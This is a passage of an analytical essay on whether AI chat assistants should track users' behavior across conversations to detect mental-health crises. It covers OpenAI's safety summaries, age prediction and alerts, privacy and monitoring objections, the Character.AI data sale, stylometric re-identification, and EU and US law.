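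In the *JMIR Mental Health* viewpoint article *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Morrin (2026) makes the clinical argument for following people over time, which is that harm often builds up over days or weeks with no single turning point. Its signs can include compulsive use, disrupted sleep, withdrawal from other people and a growing preoccupation with the chatbot, even when no message is alarming. Safety tests mostly score scripted dialogues of one to five turns, while harmful conversations can run to hundreds of exchanges.

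Several of those signs could show up in the number, timing and topics of someone's messages, so this is one of the better arguments for a baseline. But it is based on published cases and clinical experience, not new data, and some of the signs are also common in people who are well. A narrower range of subjects might suggest preoccupation, for example, but the ordinary Copilot users also narrowed their range as they settled into a routine.

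Morrin also warns that nobody can reliably read a person's mental state from a transcript, and that some of the patients at highest risk say the least. The article calls for linking transcripts, donated with consent, to health records. Such data could show how many people with the same pattern of messages stay well, if the donors include enough of them.

### Whose words are in the chat box

People paste a lot of text they did not write into chats. If the nurse pastes in a 3,000-word hospital policy and asks for a summary, her average message length rises sharply and the policy's style gets counted as hers. Zhu and colleagues set such material aside before they compared phrasing, and anyone building a baseline would have to do the same.

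AI-written text is harder to remove. One of the 19 people in the harm study asked the chatbot for a ritual message to preserve its personality, then pasted that message into many new conversations. Software that didn't recognize the text would attribute the chatbot's style to the user.

People also write on behalf of others. The nurse might ask for help with her brother's cover letter or with a message to a depressed friend, and neither request would be much evidence of her own state. Moore and colleagues told their model to ignore documents meant for someone else, and gave song lyrics about suicide as an example of what not to count.

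Role-play made up 6.4% of the conversations in InVivoGPT. A threat from a fictional villain can look like a threat from the user, especially to a model given only a few messages at a time. Moore and colleagues repeatedly revised their instructions to separate role-play from sincere statements. Even so, when two of them checked 133 messages that the model had flagged as violent thoughts, they accepted only 82. Some fiction should still be included, because one participant began by writing stories with the chatbot and came to believe it was a sentient version of a character.

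Dictation changes style and tone. If the nurse started speaking her messages, transcription software would add the capitals and commas she never types. In the donated ChatGPT data, people treated the assistant as a companion in 35% of spoken exchanges and 14% of others. A user who starts dictating could therefore suddenly appear lonelier. Separate baselines for speech and typing would help.

Users may also adapt to the model. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compared 1,000 publicly shared prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. The later prompts were less polite and more often left the requested action unstated, which the researchers attribute to people learning how much the model can infer. But they did not follow the same people over time, so newcomers with different habits could have produced the same result, as they did at Copilot. People may also pick up the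 model's vocabulary during a long chat, which is why Patel and colleagues used only opening messages.

Finally, many people use more than one assistant. If the nurse moves her Spanish practice to a rival app, her first assistant receives half as many conversations and a very different mix of topics, which could look like withdrawal. If she uses the other app all night during her manic week, the first assistant may receive nothing unusual. A provider can't correct for messages it never gets, but the assistant could ask her whether she still practices Spanish.

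## Deployed systems that already track users across conversations

OpenAI runs two systems in ChatGPT that track users across conversations and are separate from its ordinary memory. Safety summaries are short, temporary notes on earlier signs of serious risk, and they suggest that an assistant can sometimes recognize danger without a behavioral baseline. Age prediction estimates whether users are under 18 from habits such as the times of day they write, which shows that a provider can process the signals a baseline would need.

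### Notes on earlier signs of risk

Suppose the nurse asks ChatGPT how much of a common painkiller is dangerous. Nurses have good reason to ask this, and ChatGPT would normally answer. But it should answer differently if she wrote in another chat three days ago that she saw no reason to go on living. Ordinary memory may not contain that remark. According to *Your Year with ChatGPT*, an OpenAI help page about a yearly recap, the company trains ChatGPT not to save health details unless the user asks.

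OpenAI announced safety summaries in May 2026. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that a model trained for safety reasoning writes the summaries, and that ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. They cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when the model should write a summary and how long ChatGPT should consider it. OpenAI keeps the summaries for a limited time but doesn't say how long.

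The note about the nurse could be one sentence saying that she recently expressed suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT could then leave out the dose, ask whether she is safe and suggest someone to call, without knowing how she usually writes. The method works for someone who opened an account last week, and it doesn't require logging users' hours or measuring their messages. People who never write anything like this don't need a note.

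A note also helps with false alarms. Among a million users, less than 1% of the flags from the earlier detector, with 70% sensitivity and 95% specificity, were correct. If one in ten people with a recent safety summary were in danger, 61% of the same detector's flags in that group would be correct. The one-in-ten figure is invented, but people who have just written about suicide are surely at much higher risk than the average user.

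### How OpenAI tested the notes

OpenAI tested its updates on conversations designed to imitate high-risk situations and measured how often the model gave the intended safe response. The table shows the reported improvements.

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations, with GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

OpenAI doesn't say whether these percentages are relative changes or percentage points. If the older system responded safely in half of the suicide and self-harm cases, a 39% improvement across conversations could mean a rise to about 70% in relative terms, or to 89% in percentage points. A rise to only 70% would leave nearly three times as many unsafe responses. Either way, the older system must have failed in at least 28% of those cases, because a safe response rate above 72% could not improve by 39% without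 passing 100%. OpenAI chose difficult cases, though, so the failure rate in real conversations could be much lower.

The results also don't isolate the effect of the notes. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to use earlier context more carefully at the same time, so the improvement may come partly from the training. A clearer test would give the same model the same risky conversations with and without the notes. OpenAI did compare responses with and without the notes in everyday chats, and users had no meaningful preference. This suggests the notes don't make everyday responses noticeably worse, but it doesn't show how often they are wrong about someone.

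In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factuality. The factuality average could mean that most notes were slightly inaccurate or, if the lowest possible score is 1, that about five in six were fully accurate and the rest were entirely wrong.

An error matters more here than in a note about someone's favorite bands. Suppose the nurse asks how to help a depressed friend, and the model records the friend's suicidal thoughts as the nurse's own. ChatGPT might then treat her questions about medication with suspicion until the note expires. In Kwon's experiments, memory products made a similar mistake by storing rumors and other people's claims as facts. OpenAI did not report in its announcement how often the system writes notes about people who were never at risk, or how often it misses people who are.

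### When the first signs are pace and hours

A model that looks for statements of risk might not write a single safety summary about the nurse's manic week, because she never mentions suicide or hurting anyone.

OpenAI could fix part of this by widening the scope of its safety summaries. It has trained its models to respond well to users who show signs of mania or psychosis, but the summaries it has described do not cover either condition. If the nurse mentioned how little she was sleeping, a broader system could carry that into her next conversation. OpenAI says it may extend the method, but the areas it names are biology and cyber safety.

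A broader scope would not help if she said nothing about her sleep. The only evidence would then be how many messages she sent and when, and safety summaries have no record of ordinary weeks for comparison.

A similar problem can arise with suicidal thoughts, which some people have on and off for years. A note from last week shows that such a person had them then, but not whether this has been an ordinary month or the worst in five years. Keeping notes for only a short time is good for privacy, but it also deletes the earlier notes needed to make that comparison.

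### Newer measures against violence and self-harm

On October 30, 2026, OpenAI announced new measures against violence and said it planned to start rolling them out within weeks. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will be more conservative with information that could be misused if a user's recent chats contain warning signs of possible violence. This can affect even questions that look harmless, according to TecnoAndroid's *ChatGPT, stretta sui contenuti violenti e tutele per i minori*. Like a safety summary, the rule lets an earlier conversation change how ChatGPT answers a later one.

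Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that ChatGPT will also be able to end a chat in which someone seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. To apply that rule, OpenAI has to count the ended chats for each account. This count is a very simple behavioral record, but it is a baseline only if the limit depends on what is usual for the user. If everyone has the same limit, a crime novelist might reach it in a normal week, while someone who had never mentioned violence before could become preoccupied with it and stay below the limit.

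OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report on these systems in early 2027 and update it every six months. The reports will include data and anonymized examples, which may give outsiders their first idea of how often the systems are wrong.

Adults can also name a trusted contact, such as a friend or relative. OpenAI may alert that person if automated systems and trained reviewers find that the user may have discussed self-harm in a way that raises a serious safety concern, according to its Japanese announcement of the feature, *ChatGPTの「信頼できる連絡先」機能を発表* (2026). The human review matters because, at the false-alarm rates in the earlier examples, software acting alone would alert many contacts unnecessarily. But the nurse would have to set the feature up first, and Chatterjee (2026), in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find*, warns that this may be difficult for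 someone in crisis. She would therefore do better to name her sister while she is well.

### Parental alerts and the history of an account

Parents can link their ChatGPT account to a teenager's and receive an alert when OpenAI's systems flag a high-risk situation. To find out what triggers these alerts, testers for Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* opened more than a dozen new teen accounts, linked them to parent accounts and wrote openly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour. They received no alerts from these tests, but received four in their wider testing, all on accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive subjects.

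Common Sense Media concludes that alerts seem to depend on the account's history and not on how serious a message is, but the evidence is thin. OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work, and some of the new accounts had not been linked that long. Fowler (2026), who worked on the assessment, writes in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that alerts also failed well after that point.

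Chance may explain the rest. Testers using the accounts with a longer history sent 792 messages that psychiatrists had judged to need a crisis response, and received about one alert for every 200. If testers had sent 240 such messages from the new accounts, the same rate would give a 30% chance of no alerts. This estimate is rough because the system may hold back repeated alerts. A system that missed nearly all of these messages would still be a poor one, but its alerts would not necessarily depend on history.

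If Common Sense Media is right, the system collects a different kind of history from a baseline. If a teenager used ChatGPT for homework for months and then wrote about suicide for the first time, none of the earlier messages would count toward an alert. A system with a baseline would use them to detect that the new message was unusual.

In another test, the tester described voices, secret messages and three days without sleep, then told ChatGPT to forget it all because it was a joke. ChatGPT replied that it had removed the disclosures from memory, though it also suggested talking to an adult. A record of a crisis in ordinary memory is therefore easily lost. Safety summaries are separate from that memory, but their stated scope does not include psychosis.

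The other test involved reminders to take a break. The testers saw only two, each in a single conversation of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions when they spread close to 400 messages over different chats. ChatGPT seems to have measured the length of a chat, not how much the person wrote overall. If it treats adults the same way, the nurse could send sixty messages a night without a reminder, as long as she kept opening new chats.

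### How ChatGPT estimates age

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans in January 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists account age, the times of day when someone is active, usage patterns over time and the user's stated age as signals. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds the general topics people talk about. A baseline for the nurse would need several of these behavioral signals.

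ChatGPT's age-prediction system estimates whether an account probably belongs to someone under 18. If the estimate is under 18, ChatGPT switches to a version for teenagers, which limits content such as graphic violence and romantic role-play. ChatGPT also uses this safer version when the estimate is uncertain.

Age predictions can change as new signals arrive, so ChatGPT may move an adult who has used the ordinary version for months to the teen version. ChatGPT then prompts the user to verify their age through Persona, an outside company, with a live selfie, a government ID or both. Persona deletes these within seven days and sends OpenAI only the result and age-related information such as a date of birth. Once someone has verified their age, OpenAI stops running age prediction on the account. People can also object by email. OpenAI's announcement of safety summaries mentions no comparable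 way to see or correct a note.

Age prediction distinguishes between people. The system presumably learns which habits separate teenagers' accounts from adults' accounts, and a person's age group rarely changes from one week to the next. If the nurse wrote until dawn for a week after a year of steadier hours, a good age predictor should still classify her as an adult, while a system for detecting change should use the same message times to flag that week as unusual.

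Estimating a lasting characteristic may also be the easier task, as it was in the diary study by V Ganesan and colleagues. So accurate age predictions would not show that the same signals can reveal mania.

Software has to process the times of a person's activity to learn when they are typically active. OpenAI doesn't say whether it keeps dated weekly figures, which would amount to a feature series, or only a general pattern and the latest prediction.

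### How often the age estimate is wrong

OpenAI's descriptions of its age-detection system do not include error rates. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the system at one point classified about 12% of minors as adults. Around 100 million teenagers use ChatGPT each week, so that rate would misclassify about 12 million of them. OpenAI replied that its system performs to industry standards and that no such system is foolproof. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some adults have also been placed in the teen version.

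These error rates may be tolerable for detecting age but would be far too high for detecting mania. Suppose ChatGPT has a billion weekly users, 100 million of them teenagers, and the system recognizes 88% of the teenagers but wrongly flags 5% of the adults. It would flag 88 million teenagers and 45 million adults, so two thirds of its flags would be correct. The real share would probably be lower, because many teenagers give their true age and the system matters most for those who don't. If the system had the same error rates for a condition that affects 0.07% of users, only about 1% of its flags would be correct.

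Mistakes about age are also easier to correct. An adult placed in the teen version can prove their age with an ID or a selfie, while the nurse has no similar way to prove that she isn't manic. OpenAI can then use confirmed ages to learn which signals were misleading.

Common Sense Media also tested ChatGPT's age prediction, using several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 messages on topics such as puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. They eventually said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this, but none of the accounts moved to the teen version. The system that sets an account's age category either did not receive the stated age or did not act on it.

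A week may be too short a test for a system that relies on patterns of use over time. Teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, according to OpenAI figures in CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push*, so a week of normal use is less than two hours. The testers were also imitating teenagers, and their hours and habits may have looked like those of adults at work. The test can't show whether the system would have recognized a real 13-year-old after two months. OpenAI announced in late October that it had strengthened age prediction, so the result may also be out of date.

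### Statistics from old conversations

A provider that has kept transcripts doesn't have to start collecting behavioral signals in advance. *Your Year with ChatGPT* is an optional recap of how each person used the assistant in 2025 and their main themes. It requires a minimum amount of activity and leaves out temporary chats. ChatGPT generates most of it when the user opens it. According to OpenAI, even people who had memory switched off can turn memory on and, after some delay, get a recap of their earlier chats.

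OpenAI doesn't list the statistics in the recap, and a figure for a whole year would hide a single manic week, as a running average does. But software that can find the main themes in a year of someone's conversations could much more easily count the messages in each week. If the nurse asked for a baseline after a first episode, OpenAI could build one from the months before it, provided she had not deleted those chats.

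## Whether keeping behavioral signals amounts to monitoring

OpenAI could build a baseline for the nurse from her old conversations, but it's unclear whether it should. A weekly record of how and when she writes might help an assistant notice a manic episode, but a company would then hold a record of her behavior that she might not know existed.

### A test for monitoring

People use the word "monitoring" for anything from a bank's fraud checks to an ankle tag, so it helps to have a test. A full monitoring system has five features:

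- It records continuously.
- It keeps a separate record for each person.
- It infers things that the person has not disclosed.
- It can trigger action.
- Other people can read it.

A system can have some features of monitoring without being sinister. A library, for example, keeps a record of each borrower, but librarians don't normally use it to work out who is depressed.

The table applies the test to four designs. In the last one, the feature series stays on the user's phone or computer, and only the user sees it.

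| | Ordinary memory | Safety summaries | Feature series on the provider's servers | Feature series on the user's device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records continuously | No, only selected facts | No, only after signs of serious risk | Yes | Yes |
| Separate record for each person | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Infers what the user did not disclose | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes | Yes |
| Can trigger action | Changes answers | Changes answers about safety | Yes, whatever the provider decides | Only a notice to the user |
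| Others can read it | Yes, the provider | Yes, the provider | Yes, the provider | No, unless they have the device |

The series on the provider's servers has all five features, so it is fair to call it monitoring. Software infers nothing from the series until it compares one week with another, but there would be little reason to keep the series without that comparison. The same numbers on the nurse's own phone are closer to a sleep diary, because nobody else can read or act on them.

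Ordinary memory has too many gaps to count as monitoring, though it can still hold sensitive information. Dash and colleagues found health information in the saved memories of 35% of their participants. That figure is rough, because GPT-4o labeled the memories and its labels matched those of human readers only 74% of the time.

It is harder to say whether safety summaries amount to monitoring. ChatGPT keeps them only about people who have shown signs of serious risk, but software presumably has to check everyone's conversations to find those people.

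OpenAI also runs broader checks, described in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). Automated systems analyze what users write and how they behave. When they flag an account, trained staff look at the conversation and any relevant pattern of behavior over time. They can ban the user, who may appeal. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. By the five-part test, this is already a monitoring system, and it covers the nurse. A feature series would extend it to changes in her behavior that break no rule and threaten nobody.

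### The case for keeping the signals

The nurse types about 42,000 words a year at her usual rate, and her provider already stores them. Recording five weekly figures, such as her message count and the share of messages she sends late at night, would add 260 numbers a year. Someone who broke into the servers would learn more from her words, which could reveal details about her sister, her double shifts and anything she confided at 3 a.m., than from the numbers, which could show that she was up late a lot in March.

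Keeping the weekly figures might even let the provider store less data overall. With a year of them, it could delete her older chats and still have a baseline.

Providers also use some of these signals for their own purposes. OpenAI, for example, estimates users' ages partly from the hours they are active, and may restrict an account based on that estimate. It would be hard to justify letting a company use the hours the nurse is active to limit what she can read, but not to ask whether she is sleeping.

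For some people, an assistant may be the only one in a position to notice a change, such as starting to write all night. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 adults with recent mental-health concerns who had used AI for emotional support. Of these, 62% said they turned to it partly because they did not want to burden or worry another person. For 16%, AI was the only support they used, and 70% of that group had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. Because the survey recruited people who already used AI for emotional support, the shares among all users must be much lower.

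A missed crisis can also end in death. The Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Joins Bipartisan Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025) describes a letter that state attorneys general sent to 13 AI companies. It lists deaths that they connect with chatbots, including the suicides of a 14-year-old and a 16-year-old. Nobody has shown that a baseline would have prevented any of these deaths, and in some cases the messages may have been alarming enough without one. Still, if keeping a few hundred numbers per user could prevent even a small share of such deaths, many people would think it worth doing.

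### The case against keeping them

A feature series may be more sensitive than the transcripts it was computed from, even though it is much smaller. The nurse's transcripts contain a lot of Spanish verbs. An alarm derived from them that reads "possible mania, week of March 9" contains something she has told nobody and may not know herself. The evidence was already in the transcripts, but no record of her health existed until software compared the weeks.

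A table of alarms is also easier to search than transcripts. Someone looking for manic users would have to analyze every transcript, but could sort the table in a second. Language models have made the analysis easier, which weakens this objection, but a court or a new owner would still receive the alarms without having to do that analysis.

Signals kept for one purpose also tend to be used for others. Once a company has an alarm on file, people will ask after a tragedy why it did nothing, and its safest response is to act on more alarms and to act more forcefully. The company may also be tempted to use the signals commercially. Reckless spending is a sign of mania, so a system that detects mania also detects people who are likely to spend too much. ChatGPT now shows ads related to the conversation, and a company that sells expensive business courses would want to reach the nurse in the week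 when she is planning her chain of language schools.

The most serious objection for anyone who cares about detection is that people may stop confiding in the assistant. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 21% said they used AI partly because they were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One participant cares for a husband with Alzheimer's disease, and nobody else could watch him if she went into hospital. If she believed the assistant might report her, she would have the same reason to keep quiet with it.

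Suppose that 1,000 users become suicidal in a year and 600 of them tell the assistant. A behavioral baseline detects 60 of the other 400, or 15%. Some of the 600 then learn about the baseline and stop disclosing, and the baseline detects 15% of them too. If more than 70 people stop disclosing, about 12% of the 600, the assistant will detect fewer suicidal users than it would with no baseline. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. But a fairly small loss of trust could cancel the benefit of a weak detector, and the detectors tested so far are weak.

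False alarms make this worse. The earlier example had about 100 false alarms for every correct one, so most people with "possible mania" on file would never have had it.

### What users say they would accept

In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users, 82% of whom called chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. Respondents rated these conversations as more sensitive than emails but less sensitive than text messages or the state of their health. This supports the objection about new health data, because an alarm turns a chat into information about someone's health.

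Each participant also read 30 short scenarios in which an outside organization received their ChatGPT conversations, and rated how appropriate each was from 0 to 100. The scenarios varied in who received the conversations, for what purpose, and whether anyone had asked for consent. Ratings did not differ detectably between assessing mental health and improving AI products. Sharing data without telling people lowered the rating by about 4 points, and leaving in identifying details lowered it by about 2.

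The average rating was 38, so participants still disliked most of the mental-health screening scenarios. Asking for consent helped, but it did not make outside sharing acceptable to the average participant. Even a scenario with a consent request, anonymous chats and no identifying details scored only about 41.

People were more willing to let the chatbot itself use their data. In return for more personalized answers, they were on average willing to give it their chat history (63 out of 100) but not their search history (35), the contents of their device (21) or their email (17). A baseline made only from chats would therefore probably meet less resistance than one that also used a phone's sensors.

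In a smaller study of reactions to real inferences, *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) used software to draw conclusions about 18 people from their ChatGPT histories. The participants rated 215 of these conclusions, with an average comfort of 4.0 out of 5, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one. One woman said "Oh, my God, it knows" in response to the suggestion that she might be socially isolated.

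People rated their comfort with intrusive conclusions at 3.2 on average when the conclusions were not surprising, and at 1.7 when they were. A provider might avoid some of that discomfort by explaining a baseline in advance, but these ratings were of different conclusions, so the comparison doesn't prove that a warning would help.

People also disliked wrong conclusions. In one case, the software had recorded a single request as an ongoing habit. That mistake would be less likely with a proper baseline, which includes how often something happens.

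The participants were fairly comfortable with the AI company using these conclusions to improve conversations (3.8). They were much less comfortable with advertisers (2.6) or outside tools that act on a user's behalf (2.3) using them. In the survey by Tran and colleagues, the recipient made no detectable difference. The results are compatible because every recipient in that survey was outside the chat. People may care more about whether their data leaves the conversation than about where it goes next.

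Neither study covered what should happen in a crisis. Varadarajan and colleagues asked participants to rank six responses to a user who says they are thinking about suicide. Three kept the person talking, and three offered crisis resources or handed the person over to a human. They turned the rankings into a score from −3, for participants who always prefer to keep talking, to +3, for those who always prefer resources or a handover.

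| Participants | Average score |
|---|---|
| No suicidal thoughts in the past year | +1.30 |
| Some suicidal thoughts in the past year | +0.54 |
| Two or more signs of high risk | +0.07 |

On average, the people at highest risk were indifferent to being handed over to a human. Opinions varied among all participants: 22% ranked an immediate connection to a human first, and 25% ranked it last. A provider that gave everyone the same response would upset a large group, whichever response it chose.

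Participants wanted the assistant to notice a crisis, rating this 4.2 out of 5 for importance. They rated honesty about the limits of privacy slightly higher, at 4.3. None of the three studies asked about software that compares users with their own past, so how people would react to a baseline is unknown.

### What has happened to similar records

For years, schools and social networks have used software to look for people in danger. Gaggle, for example, scans students' school accounts for signs of self-harm or violence and alerts school staff. Facebook began scanning posts for suicide risk in 2017, and its reviewers can ask emergency services to check on someone. These systems look mainly for alarming content and need no baseline, but they are precedents for software that reads private or semi-private writing and can lead to a visit from a stranger.

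OpenAI's policy on violence shows how a behavioral record could acquire a new use. Its criteria for contacting the police are sensibly flexible, because a dangerous person may never mention a target, a method or a time in a chat. When those details are missing, reviewers have to rely more on other evidence, and OpenAI already has them consider patterns of behavior over time. If OpenAI had started a series to detect the nurse's sleepless weeks, the series would be an obvious thing for reviewers to consult. Sixty messages a night could then count against her if she had also written something angry about her manager.

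Ownership can also change. Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. A new company, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, won the auction for its app and business with a $24.7 million cash bid, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. The sale includes user data, except the accounts and data of users under 18. A judge still has to approve the sale, and Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026) reports that the hearing is set for December 7 and 8.

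Character.AI says this is not a sale of data to a data buyer. Engadget's *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand* explains that the new owner will run the service, and that users' data must move with it so they can keep their characters and chat histories. That argument is reasonable, since many users would be upset to lose years of conversations.

The attorneys general who oppose the sale object in their filing that the agreement places no limits on what the buyer may do with the data, including selling it, according to Engadget's *State AGs are trying to stop Character.AI*. The buyer also would not have to honor users' requests to delete their data. Character.AI's privacy policy had promised, "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration."

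IBTimes UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm* reports that the proposed sale also covered the risk scores that Character.AI had given to users it flagged. Legal Reader's *States Challenge Proposed Character.AI Data Sale* (2026) likewise mentions internal risk ratings. The company presumably created these scores to make the service safer, but a buyer would get them too. An alarm about the nurse's mental health could be sold in the same way.

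National Law Review's *Privacy Tip #512* (2026) summarizes an earlier notice in which 40 attorneys general described a similar mix of purposes. They alleged that Character.AI analyzed users' usage patterns and disclosures about their emotions and health, and used its data for personalization, age checks and making money. A provider that keeps one table of behavior for all these purposes can't easily promise to use the nurse's sleep data only for her safety.

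### Writing style as a fingerprint

A record of someone's style can also reveal who they are. In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a separate small language model on the writing of each of eight authors. Each model predicted new text by its own author better than text by the others. The method also supported the view that R. P. Thompson wrote the fifteenth Oz book, which first appeared under L. Frank Baum's name.

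Novels provide far more text than an assistant gets, but newer methods need less preparation. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025) presents a way to test whether two texts have the same author without training software on labeled examples, and it works better with larger models. In *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) combined measurements of style with a language model's reasoning to identify who wrote news articles. Their system did particularly well with a database added. A provider's file of users' style measurements could serve a similar purpose.

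Suppose the nurse complains about her hospital on an anonymous forum. Someone with the figures on her writing style could check whether the post matches them, even if her name had been removed from the file. This makes anonymizing style records, which users in the survey valued as a protection, less effective.

The risk depends on how much the record contains. PromptPrint used ten style measures to pick the right person out of 1,034 about 250 times as often as chance. But picking one person out of 1,034 takes only about 10 bits of information, compared with about 30 for one out of a billion. A few weekly figures are therefore a poor way to search the whole internet for someone, though they may be enough to check a handful of suspects. Weekly averages of embeddings would reveal more, since they also reflect what the person wrote about.

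Zhang and Zhang found that having a model rewrite a text makes its author harder to identify. Rewriting would defeat the purpose of a baseline, because it removes the habits that the software is supposed to track. The provider would do better to store only how far each week departs from the user's norm. A z-score of 2.9 for punctuation shows that the nurse's week was unusual but not how she punctuates. The software needs her normal values to calculate the score, but they could stay on her phone. The provider could also leave style out and keep only message counts and times. That might lose little useful information, because most style measures only weakly followed changes in people's symptoms.

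### European law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, forbids companies from processing health data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. A count of late-night messages becomes health data when a company uses it to conclude that someone may be manic. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the law's extra protection also covers data that reveal a sensitive fact indirectly. In a 2023 case about Facebook, it added that the protection applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, so the false alarms about mania would be health data too.

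The GDPR's exception for protecting someone's life applies only if the person is physically or legally incapable of giving consent, so it doesn't cover a user who is typing at 4 a.m. A provider that wanted to screen European users for mania would probably need their explicit consent.

The law also requires a company to say why it collects data and forbids it from later using the data for an incompatible purpose. A chat service needs the time of each message to show a conversation in order, and screening for illness is a very different purpose. On the other hand, the nurse could use her right to a copy of her data to ask for her feature series and any alarms about her.

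Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies only to inferences from biometric data, which the Act defines as data about someone's physical, physiological or behavioral characteristics.

Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, the ban covers inferring emotions from typing rhythm but not from written content. The law firm Freshfields lists keystroke patterns among the biometric data that the ban covers. Written content is not biometric, so software may infer emotions from it without breaking this rule, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* and the law firm CMS both explain. If the nurse's hospital gave her an assistant, it could infer anger from her words without violating the ban, but not from the way she hits the keys.

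Message times fall somewhere between message text and typing rhythm. A count of messages sent after midnight describes behavior without including any text, but it is very different from a record of how someone types. It also matters what the software infers. Fatigue is a physical state, not an emotion, while the status of moods is unclear, as the Future of Privacy Forum points out. Software that inferred the nurse had hardly slept might therefore be legal at work, while software that inferred she was elated might not be.

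The medical exception is unlikely to help an ordinary assistant. The guidelines limit it to approved medical devices when the use is therapeutic, and exclude general well-being monitoring, such as detecting stress or burnout.

The Act allows software to infer emotions from biometric data outside work and education, but it classifies such software as high-risk and requires its use to be disclosed. The European Commission repeats the Act's concern that emotional expression varies across cultures and situations, "and even within a single individual". A personal baseline might reduce that problem, but it would not change the software's legal category.

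The guidelines are not binding, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, so courts may interpret the law differently. Software that the AI Act allows can also break the GDPR. In 2022, before the AI Act existed, Hungary's data protection authority ordered Budapest Bank to stop analyzing emotions in voice data.

### American law

The United States has no general privacy law like the GDPR. Its federal health privacy law, HIPAA, covers hospitals, doctors, insurers and their contractors, so it usually doesn't apply to a chatbot company. HIPAA requires the nurse's hospital to protect a note about her mood in her medical file, but it may not apply to her assistant's provider, even if the provider has the same information.

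Some states have stricter rules. Washington's 2023 My Health My Data Act explicitly covers health information that a company infers from other data, including with machine learning. It would very probably cover an alarm for mania. The company needs consent to collect such information unless collecting it is necessary for a service the person requested. Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI on January 8, 2026, partly under a consumer data law that had taken effect a week earlier, according to Kilpatrick's *Kentucky Enforcement Action Against Character .AI* (2026).

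Other state laws encourage detection. California and New York require companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. A company can meet that requirement by recognizing those thoughts in what users write, without knowing how they usually behave. Qazinform's *Character.AI data sale faces growing opposition from U.S. states* (2026) reports that chatbot safety laws in California, Colorado, New York and Connecticut are due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

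Attorneys general in the United States have demanded that companies do more to protect vulnerable users, and have also gone to court to stop records about such users from being transferred. Both demands are reasonable, but a company that responds to the first by keeping more evidence of risk will also have more records to safeguard.

### Safeguards and what they cost in detection

A provider could start by asking users for permission. If only 3% opted in, and they were no more likely than others to fall ill, even a perfect detector would miss 97% of episodes. In practice, people who have been ill before would be more likely to opt in, which would make the alarms much more reliable, as in the earlier example of a bipolar program. But an opt-in system would still miss most first episodes, because few healthy people expect to need it.

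Users also need to know what they have agreed to, but frequent reminders can backfire. The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default* reports a reviewer's objection that Claude's notices about sensitive topics may not reassure someone who is struggling if a warning appears whenever they discuss the problem. A monthly summary of what the baseline contains might be a better compromise.

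Short retention would leave less data for a court or a buyer to obtain. Character.AI's users can't rely on a promise in a privacy policy to bind the next owner, but nobody can sell deleted data. Short retention would also weaken the baseline, as with the four-week one that could not flag the nurse's 18% late-night share.

A provider can avoid part of that cost by deleting the weekly values and keeping only three numbers for each signal: the number of weeks n, the mean m and the sum of squared deviations S. When a new value x arrives, software updates them like this:

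new m = m + (x − m) / (n + 1)

new S = S + (x − m) × (x − new m)

The standard deviation is the square root of S divided by one less than the number of weeks. The nurse's twelve weeks have a mean of 6% and an S of 176. If she writes 10% of her messages late in the thirteenth week, the mean rises to 6.3%, S rises to about 191, and the standard deviation is 4.0 points. The test that flagged her 18% needs only the number of weeks, the mean and S, and no one can tell from these what she did in any particular week.

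This summary works as well as the full series for detecting a large, sudden change. But nobody could later use it to remove the week when she had flu, separate night shifts from day shifts, or check whether neighboring weeks resemble each other. A slow decline would also blend into the average.

If the series is kept only on the user's device, the provider can't read it, but a controlling partner who knows the passcode could. The provider could also recalculate the same figures from any transcripts it still has. To prevent this, the user would have to delete old chats from the servers, and would then lose the baseline if they lost the phone.

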